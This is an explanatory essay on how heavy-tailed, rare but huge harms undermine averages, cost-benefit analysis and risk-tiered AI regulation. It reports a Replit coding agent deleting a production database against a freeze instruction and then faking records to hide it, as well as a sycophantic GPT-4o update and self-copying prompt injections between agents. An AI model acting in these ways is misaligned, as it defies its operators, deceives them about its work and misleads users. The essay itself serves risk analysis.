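# Heavy-tailed uncertainty in AI policy: how rare, large harms strain cost-benefit analysis and risk-based regulation

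## What are heavy-tailed harms, cost-benefit analysis and risk-based regulation?

A heavy-tailed harm is one where rare, extreme events cause a large share of the total damage. Statisticians and insurers use the idea for losses from events such as earthquakes and large fires. Heavy tails matter for AI policy because they make it hard to estimate how likely and how large harms are. Governments need those estimates for cost-benefit analysis and risk-based regulation, two of their main methods for designing and judging AI rules.

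Routine chatbot errors are the easy case because they average out. In 2022, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot made up a refund policy, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, uses as its example of an early, minor loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, likewise classes minor harm from faulty AI advice as a small, frequent accident. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a year and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong, at a cost of $100 per mistake. If the mistakes occur independently, the company should expect to pay $500,000 a year, and the actual total will be within 3 percent of that in more than 95 years out of 100.

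Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than about 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death killed roughly 137.5 million people, more than the ten earlier epidemics on the list combined (about 74 million), and the three deadliest epidemics account for nearly three quarters of all the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb object to the common comparison between deaths from pandemics and deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, because the yearly number of fatal falls, unlike the toll of a pandemic, does not suddenly multiply by a thousand.

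### Thin, heavy and fat tails

The tail of a loss distribution is the part that covers the largest losses. Analysts usually describe it with the exceedance probability, P(X > x), which is the chance that the loss X in a given period is larger than a stated amount x. They look at how fast this probability shrinks as x grows.

In a thin-tailed distribution it shrinks at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. The bell-shaped normal distribution is the familiar example. In a heavy-tailed distribution the extreme values become rarer more slowly than in any exponential distribution. A fat tail is a heavy tail that follows a power law, which in its simplest form is

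P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest loss counted and α (alpha) is the tail index. The smaller α is, the more the extremes dominate.

Two distributions with the same average loss can give very different chances of an extreme loss. Under an exponential distribution with an average loss of $1 million, the chance of a loss above $10 million is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of one above $20 million is about 1 in 485 million. Under a fat-tailed power law with α = 2 and m = $500,000, which has the same average, those chances are 1 in 400 and 1 in 1,600. Under the power law, doubling the loss divides the chance by the same number (here four), however large the loss already is.

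When the tail index α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. At α = 1, losses between 2m and 4m add as much to the average as losses between m and 2m, and each further doubling adds the same amount again, so the sum grows without limit. When α is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last. Real losses are finite, since a pandemic, for example, cannot kill more people than are alive. *Understanding the Improbable*, Conte and Kelly's (2021) survey of fat tails in environmental economics, interprets an infinite mean or variance in a fitted model as a sign that the data contain few or no events near the true upper limit.

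Low tail indices are not unusual. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gathers published tail-index estimates for many kinds of loss, some of which appear below. The right-hand column follows from the formula, since a loss ten times larger is 10^α times rarer.

| Kind of loss | Published tail index (α) | How many times rarer a tenfold larger loss is |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | 4 to 32 |
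| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 to 5 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 to 5 |
| Operational losses at banks | 0.7 to 1.2 | 5 to 16 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 | 7 |

Whether a harm looks heavy-tailed can depend on what is measured. Conte and Kelly point out that hurricane intensity looks thin-tailed. When Hurricane Patricia set a new record for low central pressure in 2015, it beat the old one by 1.1 percent. Hurricane damage, however, looks heavy-tailed. Under the normal distribution that best fits US damage figures, only 1 storm in 100 should cost more than $31.1 billion, yet 3 of the 71 storms in the data did. Damage depends partly on the value of what lies in a storm's path, which varies much more widely than wind speed.

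Every fat tail is heavy, but some heavy tails are not fat, as the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) notes. The usual example is the log-normal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply together. Its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power law, and its mean is finite. Telling a log-normal from a fat-tailed distribution takes more data than historical records usually contain. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics works out to a tail index of about 0.6 (they report the inverse, 1.62, so a larger number in their notation means a fatter tail). Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, refitted the same 72 events. A power law fitted the 43 epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths acceptably, but a log-normal fitted all 72, and artificial data drawn from it looked no different from the real record.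 Both sides agree that the tail is heavy but disagree about whether it is fat, and so about whether the underlying average is a meaningful number.

### Tails of harm and tails of ignorance

A heavy tail can describe the distribution of harms themselves or an analyst's beliefs about an unknown quantity, and people often confuse the two. Hurricane damage is an example of the first, since storms recur, insurers record the losses, and a few losses are enormous. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a single number, so what economists call its fat tail describes beliefs about it. Analysts assign a non-negligible probability to very high values because the evidence cannot rule them out.

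Limited data can give a forecast a fat tail even when the underlying distribution has a thin one. Suppose an analyst knows that a quantity follows a normal distribution but has only a few observations from which to estimate its spread. The forecast has to average over all the spreads that might be true, including some large ones, and the result is a Student t distribution, which has a fat tail. Its tail index rises with each new observation, so the tail gets thinner. Conte and Kelly describe an argument of this form about climate sensitivity.

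Dividing by an uncertain number has a similar effect. Chen and Wang give the example of a number U that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The value of 1/U exceeds x exactly when U is below 1/x, which has probability 1/x, so 1/U follows a power law with a tail index of 1. Climate feedbacks are a physical parallel, as when warming melts ice and the darker surface causes further warming. Modest uncertainty about the strength of each feedback can therefore produce a fat tail in total warming.

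Research can shrink a tail that comes from ignorance, which is a reason to fund it before settling on a policy. More years of hurricane records would sharpen the estimate of the damage tail but wouldn't make any hurricane less damaging. A distribution for an AI catastrophe that has never happened has to be based at least partly on beliefs, because there is no record of such events to fit.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

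All of this assumes that someone can supply a probability distribution, even a crude one. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each argued that sometimes nobody can. Knight used "risk" for cases with measurable probabilities and "uncertainty" for the rest. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) applies the distinction to regulation. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death from an activity is a risk. Under Knightian uncertainty, regulators can name the possible outcomes but cannot say how probable each one is. Sunstein calls the case between these two bounded uncertainty, where regulators know only that the probability lies in some range, say between 1 and 10 percent. Ignorance goes further than Knightian uncertainty, because regulators cannot even name the harms.

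Many policy writers now use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can assign probabilities with confidence. Farber (2022) explains in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that catastrophes often involve deep uncertainty because they are either very rare, such as global pandemics from new viruses, or unprecedented, such as runaway AI. Sunstein adds that the parts of a complicated system may interact in ways that no one can predict. According to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, uncertainty about AI is currently greater than uncertainty about climate change, pandemics or genetic modification, though full quantification is difficult in those fields too.

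Some people reject the category of deep uncertainty because, on a standard view in economics, a person can always form a subjective probability, if only by asking which bets they would take. Sunstein answers with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the figure. The example shows that a person can have a probability that isn't solid enough to support a costly regulation, though it doesn't show that the probability is meaningless. The two sides also disagree less than it seems. When there is very little evidence, an analyst who insists on writing down probabilities will often end up with a fat-tailed distribution, and a colleague who declines to write them down will call the same state of knowledge deep uncertainty.

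### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis judges a policy by its expected benefits minus its expected costs, both measured in money. For example, suppose an AI tool answers 10 million questions a year from hospital staff about drug doses, and audits have shown that 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong. A proposed rule would require a second automated check on each answer. The figures in this example are invented, except for the value placed on a death.

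1. List the outcomes. A wrong answer may do no harm, injure a patient or kill one. The check would cost $15 million to build and $8 million a year to run.
2. Assign probabilities. There are 10,000 wrong answers a year. If 1 in 100 of them injures someone and 1 in 5,000 kills someone, the tool causes 100 injuries and 2 deaths in an average year. The check would catch half the errors and so prevent 50 injuries and 1 death.
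3. Put a money value on the outcomes. At $20,000 per injury and $14.2 million per death, the yearly benefit is $15.2 million.
4. Discount and sum. Money in later years counts for less than money today. The benefit exceeds the running cost by $7.2 million a year, which over five years, at a discount rate of 3 percent, is worth about $33 million now. After the $15 million for building the check, the rule comes out ahead by about $18 million.

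The second and third steps together give the expected loss with and without the rule. An expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

The $14.2 million is the value of a statistical life, the amount that agencies put on preventing one expected death, not on any particular person's life. Economists estimate it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is the current value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department adjusts the value for prices and real incomes, and for 2012 it was $9.1 million.

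Dosing errors suit this method well. Thousands occur each year, so auditors can measure the error rate, and each error can do only limited damage.

### Risk-based regulation

While cost-benefit analysis evaluates a proposed rule, risk-based regulation sorts the products and uses that rules apply to, and imposes stricter duties as the assessed probability and severity of harm increase. A regulator might leave a spam filter alone, require documentation and testing for the dosing tool, and ban some uses outright. The EU's AI Act has tiers of this sort. This approach spares makers of harmless products from paperwork, sends inspectors where they can do the most good, and avoids the need to put a price on a life.

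A simple risk score multiplies probability by severity, each rated from 1 to 5. A chatbot that often gives slightly wrong refund advice rates 5 for probability and 1 for severity, for a score of 5. A system with a remote chance of contributing to a pandemic rates 1 and 5, so it also scores 5. The scores match because severity has only five levels and the top level has no upper limit. An accident that kills a hundred people and one that kills ten million may both rate 5 for severity. This hardly matters when harms are of broadly similar size, as they are for most products that regulators deal with.

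*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes the broader criticism that risk-based AI rules treat risk as an attribute of the individual system and assume that regulators can list the harms in advance. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it does not measure how many harms such lists miss. Cost-benefit analysis also requires someone to list the possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analyzing the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), raises the question of what a biological weapon designed with AI assistance would look like. Until analysts can describe such an event, they have no basis for a distribution of the losses it would cause, which even the simplest exponential model requires.

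Both methods also need usable probabilities. Suppose the check on the dosing tool would also prevent a faulty update that sends the same wrong dose to every hospital at once and kills 10,000 people. This is a correlated loss, which strikes many parties together because of a shared cause. If the chance of this happening is 1 in 1,000 a year, the check prevents an expected 10 deaths a year, a benefit of $142 million and more than nine times all the rule's other benefits. If the chance is 1 in a million, the benefit is $142,000 a year and hardly affects the result. Ten thousand ordinary errors a year provide almost no evidence about which probability is closer to the truth. A regulator grading the tool lacks the same evidence when choosing a score for probability.

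The remaining requirement is a stable average. An expected loss is an average over all possible outcomes, and severity grades rely on a similar idea of a typical bad outcome. If the tail index is 1 or below, there is no finite average unless the analyst sets an upper limit on losses, and then the average depends on that limit. Even when the index is somewhat above 1, much of the average can come from events larger than any on record.

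## Why does an average mislead when harms are heavy-tailed?

The mean of a power law with smallest loss m and tail index α is

m × α / (α − 1)

provided that α is above 1. As α falls toward 1, the mean grows without limit. The variance, which measures how widely losses spread around the mean, is infinite at any α of 2 or below. When α lies between 1 and 2, a true average exists but the usual margin of error for it does not, because statisticians calculate that margin from the variance.

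Suppose that incidents of some kind cost at least $1 million each and follow a power law with α = 1.1. (Whether real AI losses have a tail like this is a separate question.) The mean cost is $11 million, but the median is about $1.9 million, and 93 percent of incidents cost less than the mean. The worst 1 percent of incidents, those above about $66 million, account for about 66 percent of the expected loss. A rule that prevented every incident below $66 million would stop 99 percent of incidents but leave about two thirds of the expected loss.

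The mean is also very sensitive to α. At α = 1.05, the mean nearly doubles to $21 million, while the median rises only from $1.88 million to $1.94 million. Someone who studied typical incidents would hardly notice the difference between the two cases.

### Averages of past incidents

Suppose a regulator averages the losses in a record of 1,000 of these incidents, with α = 1.1. The average is typically near $6 million, and about nine records in ten give an average below the true mean of $11 million. The largest loss in a typical record of this size is about $745 million, but losses bigger than that account for about half of the true mean, and most records contain too few of them. About 1 record in 50 contains a loss above $20 billion, which by itself adds more than $20 million to the average, so a regulator with such a record will greatly overestimate the mean.

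When harms are heavy-tailed, more data improves the average very slowly. With a thin tail, four times as many observations halve the typical error. In this example, halving the typical shortfall takes about 2,000 times as many incidents, so even a record of 2 million incidents would usually give an average of only about $8.5 million. In *How Much Data Do You Need*, Taleb (2018) calculated how many observations different distributions need to give an average as stable as one from a normal distribution. He found that a power law with α of about 1.14, often called the 80/20 rule, needs more than a billion times as many. Even at α = 3, where the variance is finite, matching 30 observations from a normal distribution took 543.

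*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that nobody can properly estimate the mean of a very fat-tailed loss directly from the sample average. Estimating α from all the losses and putting it into the formula for the mean removes most of the downward bias, but the result is still imprecise. Even if the regulator knew that all 1,000 losses followed an exact power law, a typical 95 percent confidence interval for α would run from about 1.035 to 1.17, which implies a mean between $7 million and $30 million.

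Uncertainty about α also raises the expected loss. If α is equally likely to be 1.05 or 1.15, the expected loss is about $14 million, more than the $11 million at the midpoint, because lowering α raises the mean by more than an equal increase in α reduces it. In the far tail, nearly all the largest losses come from the case with α = 1.05. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) argues on these grounds that estimates from samples usually make tails look thinner than they are.

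The worst event so far is also a poor guide. Conte and Kelly contrast fat-tailed losses with the 100-meter dash, where new records are typically close to old ones. In the example, a loss that breaks the record is on average 11 times the old record, although half of such losses are less than 1.9 times as large. Rainfall can jump similarly. Beaumont, Texas, normally gets about 0.2 inches a day in late August, but Hurricane Harvey brought 22.33 inches on August 30, 2017.

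Averages can also mislead developers who test AI systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that standard evaluations reward better average performance, so a system can score very well while making a handful of extreme errors. The paper proposes presuming that any catastrophic failure rate above zero is unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. This standard is demanding because no finite number of passed tests can establish a rate of zero.

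### Quiet records

If a disaster has probability p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

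Thirty quiet years are therefore compatible with a yearly probability as high as 10 percent. Four quiet years, roughly the time since chatbots came into wide use, are too few for the shortcut, but the exact upper bound is 53 percent. Showing that the yearly chance of the faulty update to the hospital dosing tool is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 quiet years. The calculation also assumes that the yearly probability stays the same, and a quiet year with older AI models may be weak evidence about the risk from newer ones.

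A regulator who treats the upper bound from the rule of three as a best estimate could reject a safe product. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent. But the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients. Combining the new agent's clean record with a prior belief based on the older agent gives an estimated risk of 0.022 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 0.11 percent.

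This is a good argument against treating every untried technology as if its risk were at the upper bound. It works less well for an unprecedented AI disaster, because there is no older agent with a known rate. Winkler and his colleagues also show that when no events have been recorded, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, even among priors that statisticians regard as neutral.

When event sizes are heavy-tailed, long spells without a large event are normal. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. There were 19 large wars up to 1939 and only 5 from 1940 to 2003, a pattern scholars call the long peace. Clauset then simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62 percent of them included a stretch at least as long and peaceful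 as the one after 1939. By his calculation, the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

*Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) reviews other analyses that do find signs of a change. They identify 1950 and 1965 as possible turning points for interstate wars, while studies with a broader sample of wars point to about 1950, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates. Clauset's result rules out a dramatic change but not a smaller one. The spread of candidate dates suggests that nearly two centuries of data are not enough to settle whether a change occurred.

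Clean test results for AI agents can be equally weak evidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. They want to be 97.5 percent confident that the agent's chance of finishing the whole task in real use is at most 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts at individual steps, or 185 with a more exact calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only 10 attempts. Both limits assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any step in real use than in the tests, which the tests cannot check.

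### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations. Its most common method discards the ordinary losses and fits a curve only to those above a high threshold u. Under fairly general conditions, losses beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given that X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

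Here y is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, σ sets the scale, and ξ (xi) sets the shape. A positive ξ means a fat tail with α = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential distribution, and a negative ξ means that losses have a finite maximum. Analysts can therefore estimate the kind of tail from the data, and then extrapolate to losses larger than any on record. Conte and Kelly explain that leaving out the smaller losses helps because these are so numerous that a curve fitted to all the losses often matches the middle of the distribution better than the tail.

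The threshold is hard to choose because ordinary losses distort the fit if it is too low, and few losses are left to fit if it is too high. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures for choosing it and suggest that a fit needs at least about 20 losses above the threshold. Analysts often pick one threshold and ignore the uncertainty in that choice. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) warns that this can make the results look more or less certain than they are.

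A regulator who keeps the worst 5 percent of 1,000 incidents has 50 losses to work with. The standard error of ξ is then about (1 + ξ)/√50, or 0.27 in the running example. The 95 percent interval for α runs from about 0.7, where the mean is infinite, to about 2.6, where even the variance is finite. Ruling out an infinite mean would take about 1,700 losses above the threshold, or about 34,000 incidents in total. For comparison, the part of Clauset's data that he fitted with a power law contained 51 wars.

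The method does better with long records of a stable process. Belzile and Davison apply it to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016, which had 3,311 rainy days. Their estimates of ξ varied with the threshold, but their estimate of the 100-year rainfall stayed fairly steady.

Researchers have also used extreme value theory to forecast how AI models behave when many people use them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to draw harmful information from a model. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extrapolated from at most 1,000 test queries to as many as 90,000. Their forecast for the most dangerous query was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a forecast based on the whole distribution of scores. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026)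 takes a similar approach, using 30 percent of 7,725 queries to forecast risk on the rest.

These studies show that the tail can be predictable when developers can run thousands of cheap tests. But they forecast the probability of a bad output, which can never exceed 1, and not the size of the resulting damage. Their forecasts also depend on real users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers did.

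### Real losses have limits

Real losses have an upper limit, so every real harm has a finite mean. How much this helps a regulator depends on how high the limit is.

The simplest way to build in a limit is to count any loss above a cap H as exactly H. For α other than 1, the mean is then

m + m × (1 − (m/H)^(α−1)) / (α − 1)

With m = $1 million, the formula gives these averages (the column for α = 1 uses m + m × ln(H/m) instead):

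| Cap on a single loss | Mean at α = 1.1 | Mean at α = 1 | Mean at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6.0 million | $7.9 million | $24 million |
| $100 billion | $7.8 million | $12.5 million | $103 million |
| $10 trillion | $9.0 million | $17.1 million | $417 million |
| No cap | $11 million | infinite | infinite |

The objection holds when α = 1.1 and the cap is $1 billion. The true mean is then $6 million, and the average of 1,000 incidents will usually be within about $2 million of it. A regulator with good reason to believe in such a cap can trust the average of past incidents.

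At α = 0.7, which is within the range published for bank losses, the mean is finite but depends mostly on the cap. Raising the cap from $1 billion to $10 trillion multiplies the mean by 17. Past losses are almost no help in choosing between caps that are well above the losses seen so far. In a typical record of 1,000 incidents, the largest loss would be about $33 billion, yet with a $10 trillion cap, losses above $33 billion account for 88 percent of the mean.

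Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a smoother way to handle the limit. They stretch the loss scale so that losses far below the cap barely change while the cap moves to infinity. They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched data and convert the result back to the original scale. They call the resulting average the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data. Cirillo and Taleb later applied the method to epidemics, with world population as the cap. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses the same approach for armed conflicts with more than 145,000 victims, and estimates a finite standard deviation three times the one calculated directly from the sample.

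Someone still has to supply the cap for this method. The damage a company causes to other people can exceed its capital, which is the most the company itself can lose, so a cap that is right for an insurer or a shareholder may be far too low for a regulator.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often use two measures instead of the average. Value at risk is the loss that only a small share of cases exceed. In the running example, where α = 1.1, the 99 percent value at risk is $66 million, which 1 incident in 100 exceeds. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases that exceed the value at risk, here about $720 million.

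Value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the worst cases are, which makes it easier to estimate but is also its main weakness. An exponential distribution with the same $11 million mean has a 99 percent value at risk of $51 million, not far from the heavy-tailed distribution's $66 million, but its expected shortfall is only $62 million. A regulator who looked only at value at risk would see two fairly similar risks.

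Value at risk can also understate the danger of combined risks when each is measured separately. Suppose that two AI systems each have a 0.7 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss in a given year, independently, and otherwise cause none. The 99 percent value at risk of each system alone is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1 percent. The chance that at least one of them causes a loss is about 1.4 percent, so their combined value at risk is $1 billion. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* treats this as one of the main criticisms of the measure and gives an example with Pareto-distributed losses.

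Expected shortfall avoids both faults, but it is still an average of the tail. For a power law it equals the value at risk multiplied by α/(α − 1), the same factor that makes the mean unstable. If α falls from 1.1 to 1.05, the 99 percent value at risk rises from $66 million to $80 million, while expected shortfall rises from about $720 million to $1.7 billion. When α is 1 or below, value at risk is still finite but expected shortfall is not. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that this case appears in studies of operational losses at banks.

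With 1,000 incidents, a direct estimate of the 99 percent expected shortfall is the average of the ten largest losses. In the running example, this estimate is typically a little above $200 million, less than a third of the true figure. Later losses may not reveal such an error quickly. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) simulated forecasters who understated value at risk and expected shortfall by a constant factor, and measured how many observations a statistical test needed to detect the understatement. In most scenarios, even large understatements took a large sample to detect, and in the worst case 6,000 observations were not enough. Considerably smaller samples were needed when the tails were less heavy.

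## Are the harms from AI systems heavy-tailed?

Nobody knows yet whether harms from AI systems are heavy-tailed, because no public database consistently records the money and lives lost in AI incidents. The databases contain incident counts, rough severity ratings and news reports, which are not enough to estimate a tail index. The argument that AI harms are heavy-tailed therefore depends mainly on reasoning about how AI systems could fail. Some of the conditions for very large failures already exist, such as thousands of companies relying on the same few models.

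### What the incident databases measure

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) scores how concentrated each kind of harm is across the 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of June 2026. Environmental harm was the most concentrated and malicious content the least.

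The score measures how unevenly incidents fall across the rating levels, and it is highest when every incident has the same rating. Environmental harm scored 0.4612, just below the maximum of 0.4619, because nearly all the incidents have the same low rating for it. A high score is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail, in which a few disasters cause most of the damage. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high score does not by itself mean greater severity.

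The ratings also can't show how much of the total harm comes from the worst incidents, because the scale doesn't specify how much worse a 5 is than a 1. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and 10 are rated 5. If each step up the scale doubles the loss, the ten worst incidents together cost about a seventh as much as the 1,166 mild ones. If each step multiplies the loss by ten, they cost about 86 times as much.

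Severity ratings of autonomous vehicle incidents are weak evidence of a thin tail, because they describe each incident's impact on national security. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 such incidents from 2014 to 2025, of which 96 percent were rated negligible or minor and none severe. The three rated substantial, the next category above minor, include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software, but not the 2016 death of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot or the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car.

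*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a power law in the number of news reports per AI incident. It groups 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.87 each, and fits an exponent of about 2.53 to the most heavily covered incidents. However, news coverage can differ greatly from harm. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may attract more reports than a faulty system that denies thousands of people their benefits.

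Even the tail of news coverage depends on how the researchers grouped the reports. Their software looked for matches among the 150 most similar reports in each of two searches. The largest incident has 151 reports, so this limit may have cut off the tail. A looser rule for merging reports grouped more than 260,000 of them into a single "incident".

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

AI incidents appear to be growing much more slowly than AI use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of incidents with an index of usage from 2023 to 2025. The incident index combines reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on things like banned accounts. The usage index combines measures such as ChatGPT's weekly users and companies' spending on AI models. Incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and usage by about 350 percent, so incidents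 per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent over the two years. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 versions that left out one or two of the data series.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The comparison has only three yearly data points, and the company figures include misuse that the companies stopped before it did harm. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about 12 percent. The real improvement could be larger, because OpenAI may have caught a larger share of violations in 2025.

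*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also argues that the largest losses per incident are rising. After the Air Canada refund case, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google. The company blames false claims in Google's AI search results for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies. According to the report, each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

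This evidence is a short list of cases, and many of the amounts are allegations or guesses about settlements. The trend also applies only to generative AI, since the Tesla and Uber deaths happened years before the Air Canada case.

The two trends are compatible because one concerns how often incidents happen and the other concerns how bad the worst ones are. Developers may be fixing small, common mistakes while customers give AI agents more important jobs. A chatbot that invents a refund policy can cost a company a few hundred dollars. A coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion.

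The largest loss can also rise without any change in the tail. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the largest of n losses typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If the annual number of incidents quadruples over two years and α stays at 1.1, the typical largest loss in a year grows about 3.5-fold. A series of ever larger cases is therefore weak evidence that the tail is getting fatter.

A falling incident rate also doesn't guarantee a lower expected loss. In the earlier example, incidents cost at least $1 million each, with α = 1.1 and a mean of $11 million. If α fell to 1.02, the mean would rise to $51 million, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of an 80 percent fall in the incident rate.

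### When many companies share one model

Correlated losses are probably the clearest way AI could cause unusually large damage. Suppose 10,000 companies use AI systems, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that costs $5 million. The expected total loss is $500 million a year, whether or not the failures have a common cause.

If the failures are independent, about 100 companies have one in a typical year. The total cost is $500 million, give or take $50 million, and the chance that it exceeds $700 million is below 1 in 10,000. If all the failures share one cause, such as a defect in a model that every company uses, then nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 10,000 companies have a failure, which costs $50 billion in total.

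Reality probably lies in between. The middle column below assumes that a tenth of each company's risk comes from a shared cause.

| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk is shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Standard deviation | $50 million | $1.6 billion | $5 billion |
| Loss in a typical year | about $500 million | about $450 million | zero |
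| Chance of a $50 billion loss | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Even this small amount of sharing makes the standard deviation about 30 times larger. The sharing would also be hard to detect, because ten years of records would have a 99 percent chance of containing only ordinary years, with losses close to $450 million. A regulator with those records could easily conclude that the failures were independent.

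Many companies already use the same AI models. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, and three cloud companies supply about 60 percent of the computing services that AI agents run on. A change to one model can reach all its users at once. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed it a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing some people's delusions.

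Failures may be less correlated than these market shares suggest, because each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider. Backups help most in an outage, which everyone notices, and less when a model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

Centralization can also limit the damage, since a provider can repair a model for all its customers at once. Abraham and colleagues contrast self-driving cars with deepfake software. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of the 2018 death, but nobody can recall deepfake tools that people have copied thousands of times.

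A shared cause does not by itself produce a heavy tail, because the loss in this example can never exceed $50 billion. A fat tail could arise if the number of companies that depend on each model follows a power law. If every model is equally likely to fail and each affected company loses the same amount, the loss per failure has the same tail index as the number of companies per model. Regulators could therefore learn something about the tail before any disaster by counting the companies that depend on each model. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nobody tracks this systematically, although insurers already exclude some losses from failures at model providers.

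### Cascades between systems

In a cascade, one failure causes others. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a power cut that disables internet services, which then causes more power cuts. The paper suggests that something similar could happen if AI systems controlled the water supply that cools the data centers that AI systems run on.

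A standard model of cascades shows how a heavy tail can arise. Suppose each failure triggers R further failures on average. If R is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R reaches 1, cascade size follows a power law with a tail index of one half, so its mean is infinite in an unlimited network. When R is below 1, the probability of very large cascades falls much faster with size than it would under a power law. Connections between AI systems therefore matter most when R is close to 1, but Kolt and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how close real systems are.

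Researchers have shown that attacks can cascade between AI agents, because some prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) can copy themselves from one agent to another. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, as of July 2026 such attacks existed only as demonstrations and had not caused a major loss.

### Capability thresholds

AI capabilities sometimes appear suddenly. A model's average error in training tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, but Kolt and colleagues explain that its specific abilities are much harder to predict. GPT-3, released in 2020, had a similar structure to earlier models but could learn new tasks from a few examples.

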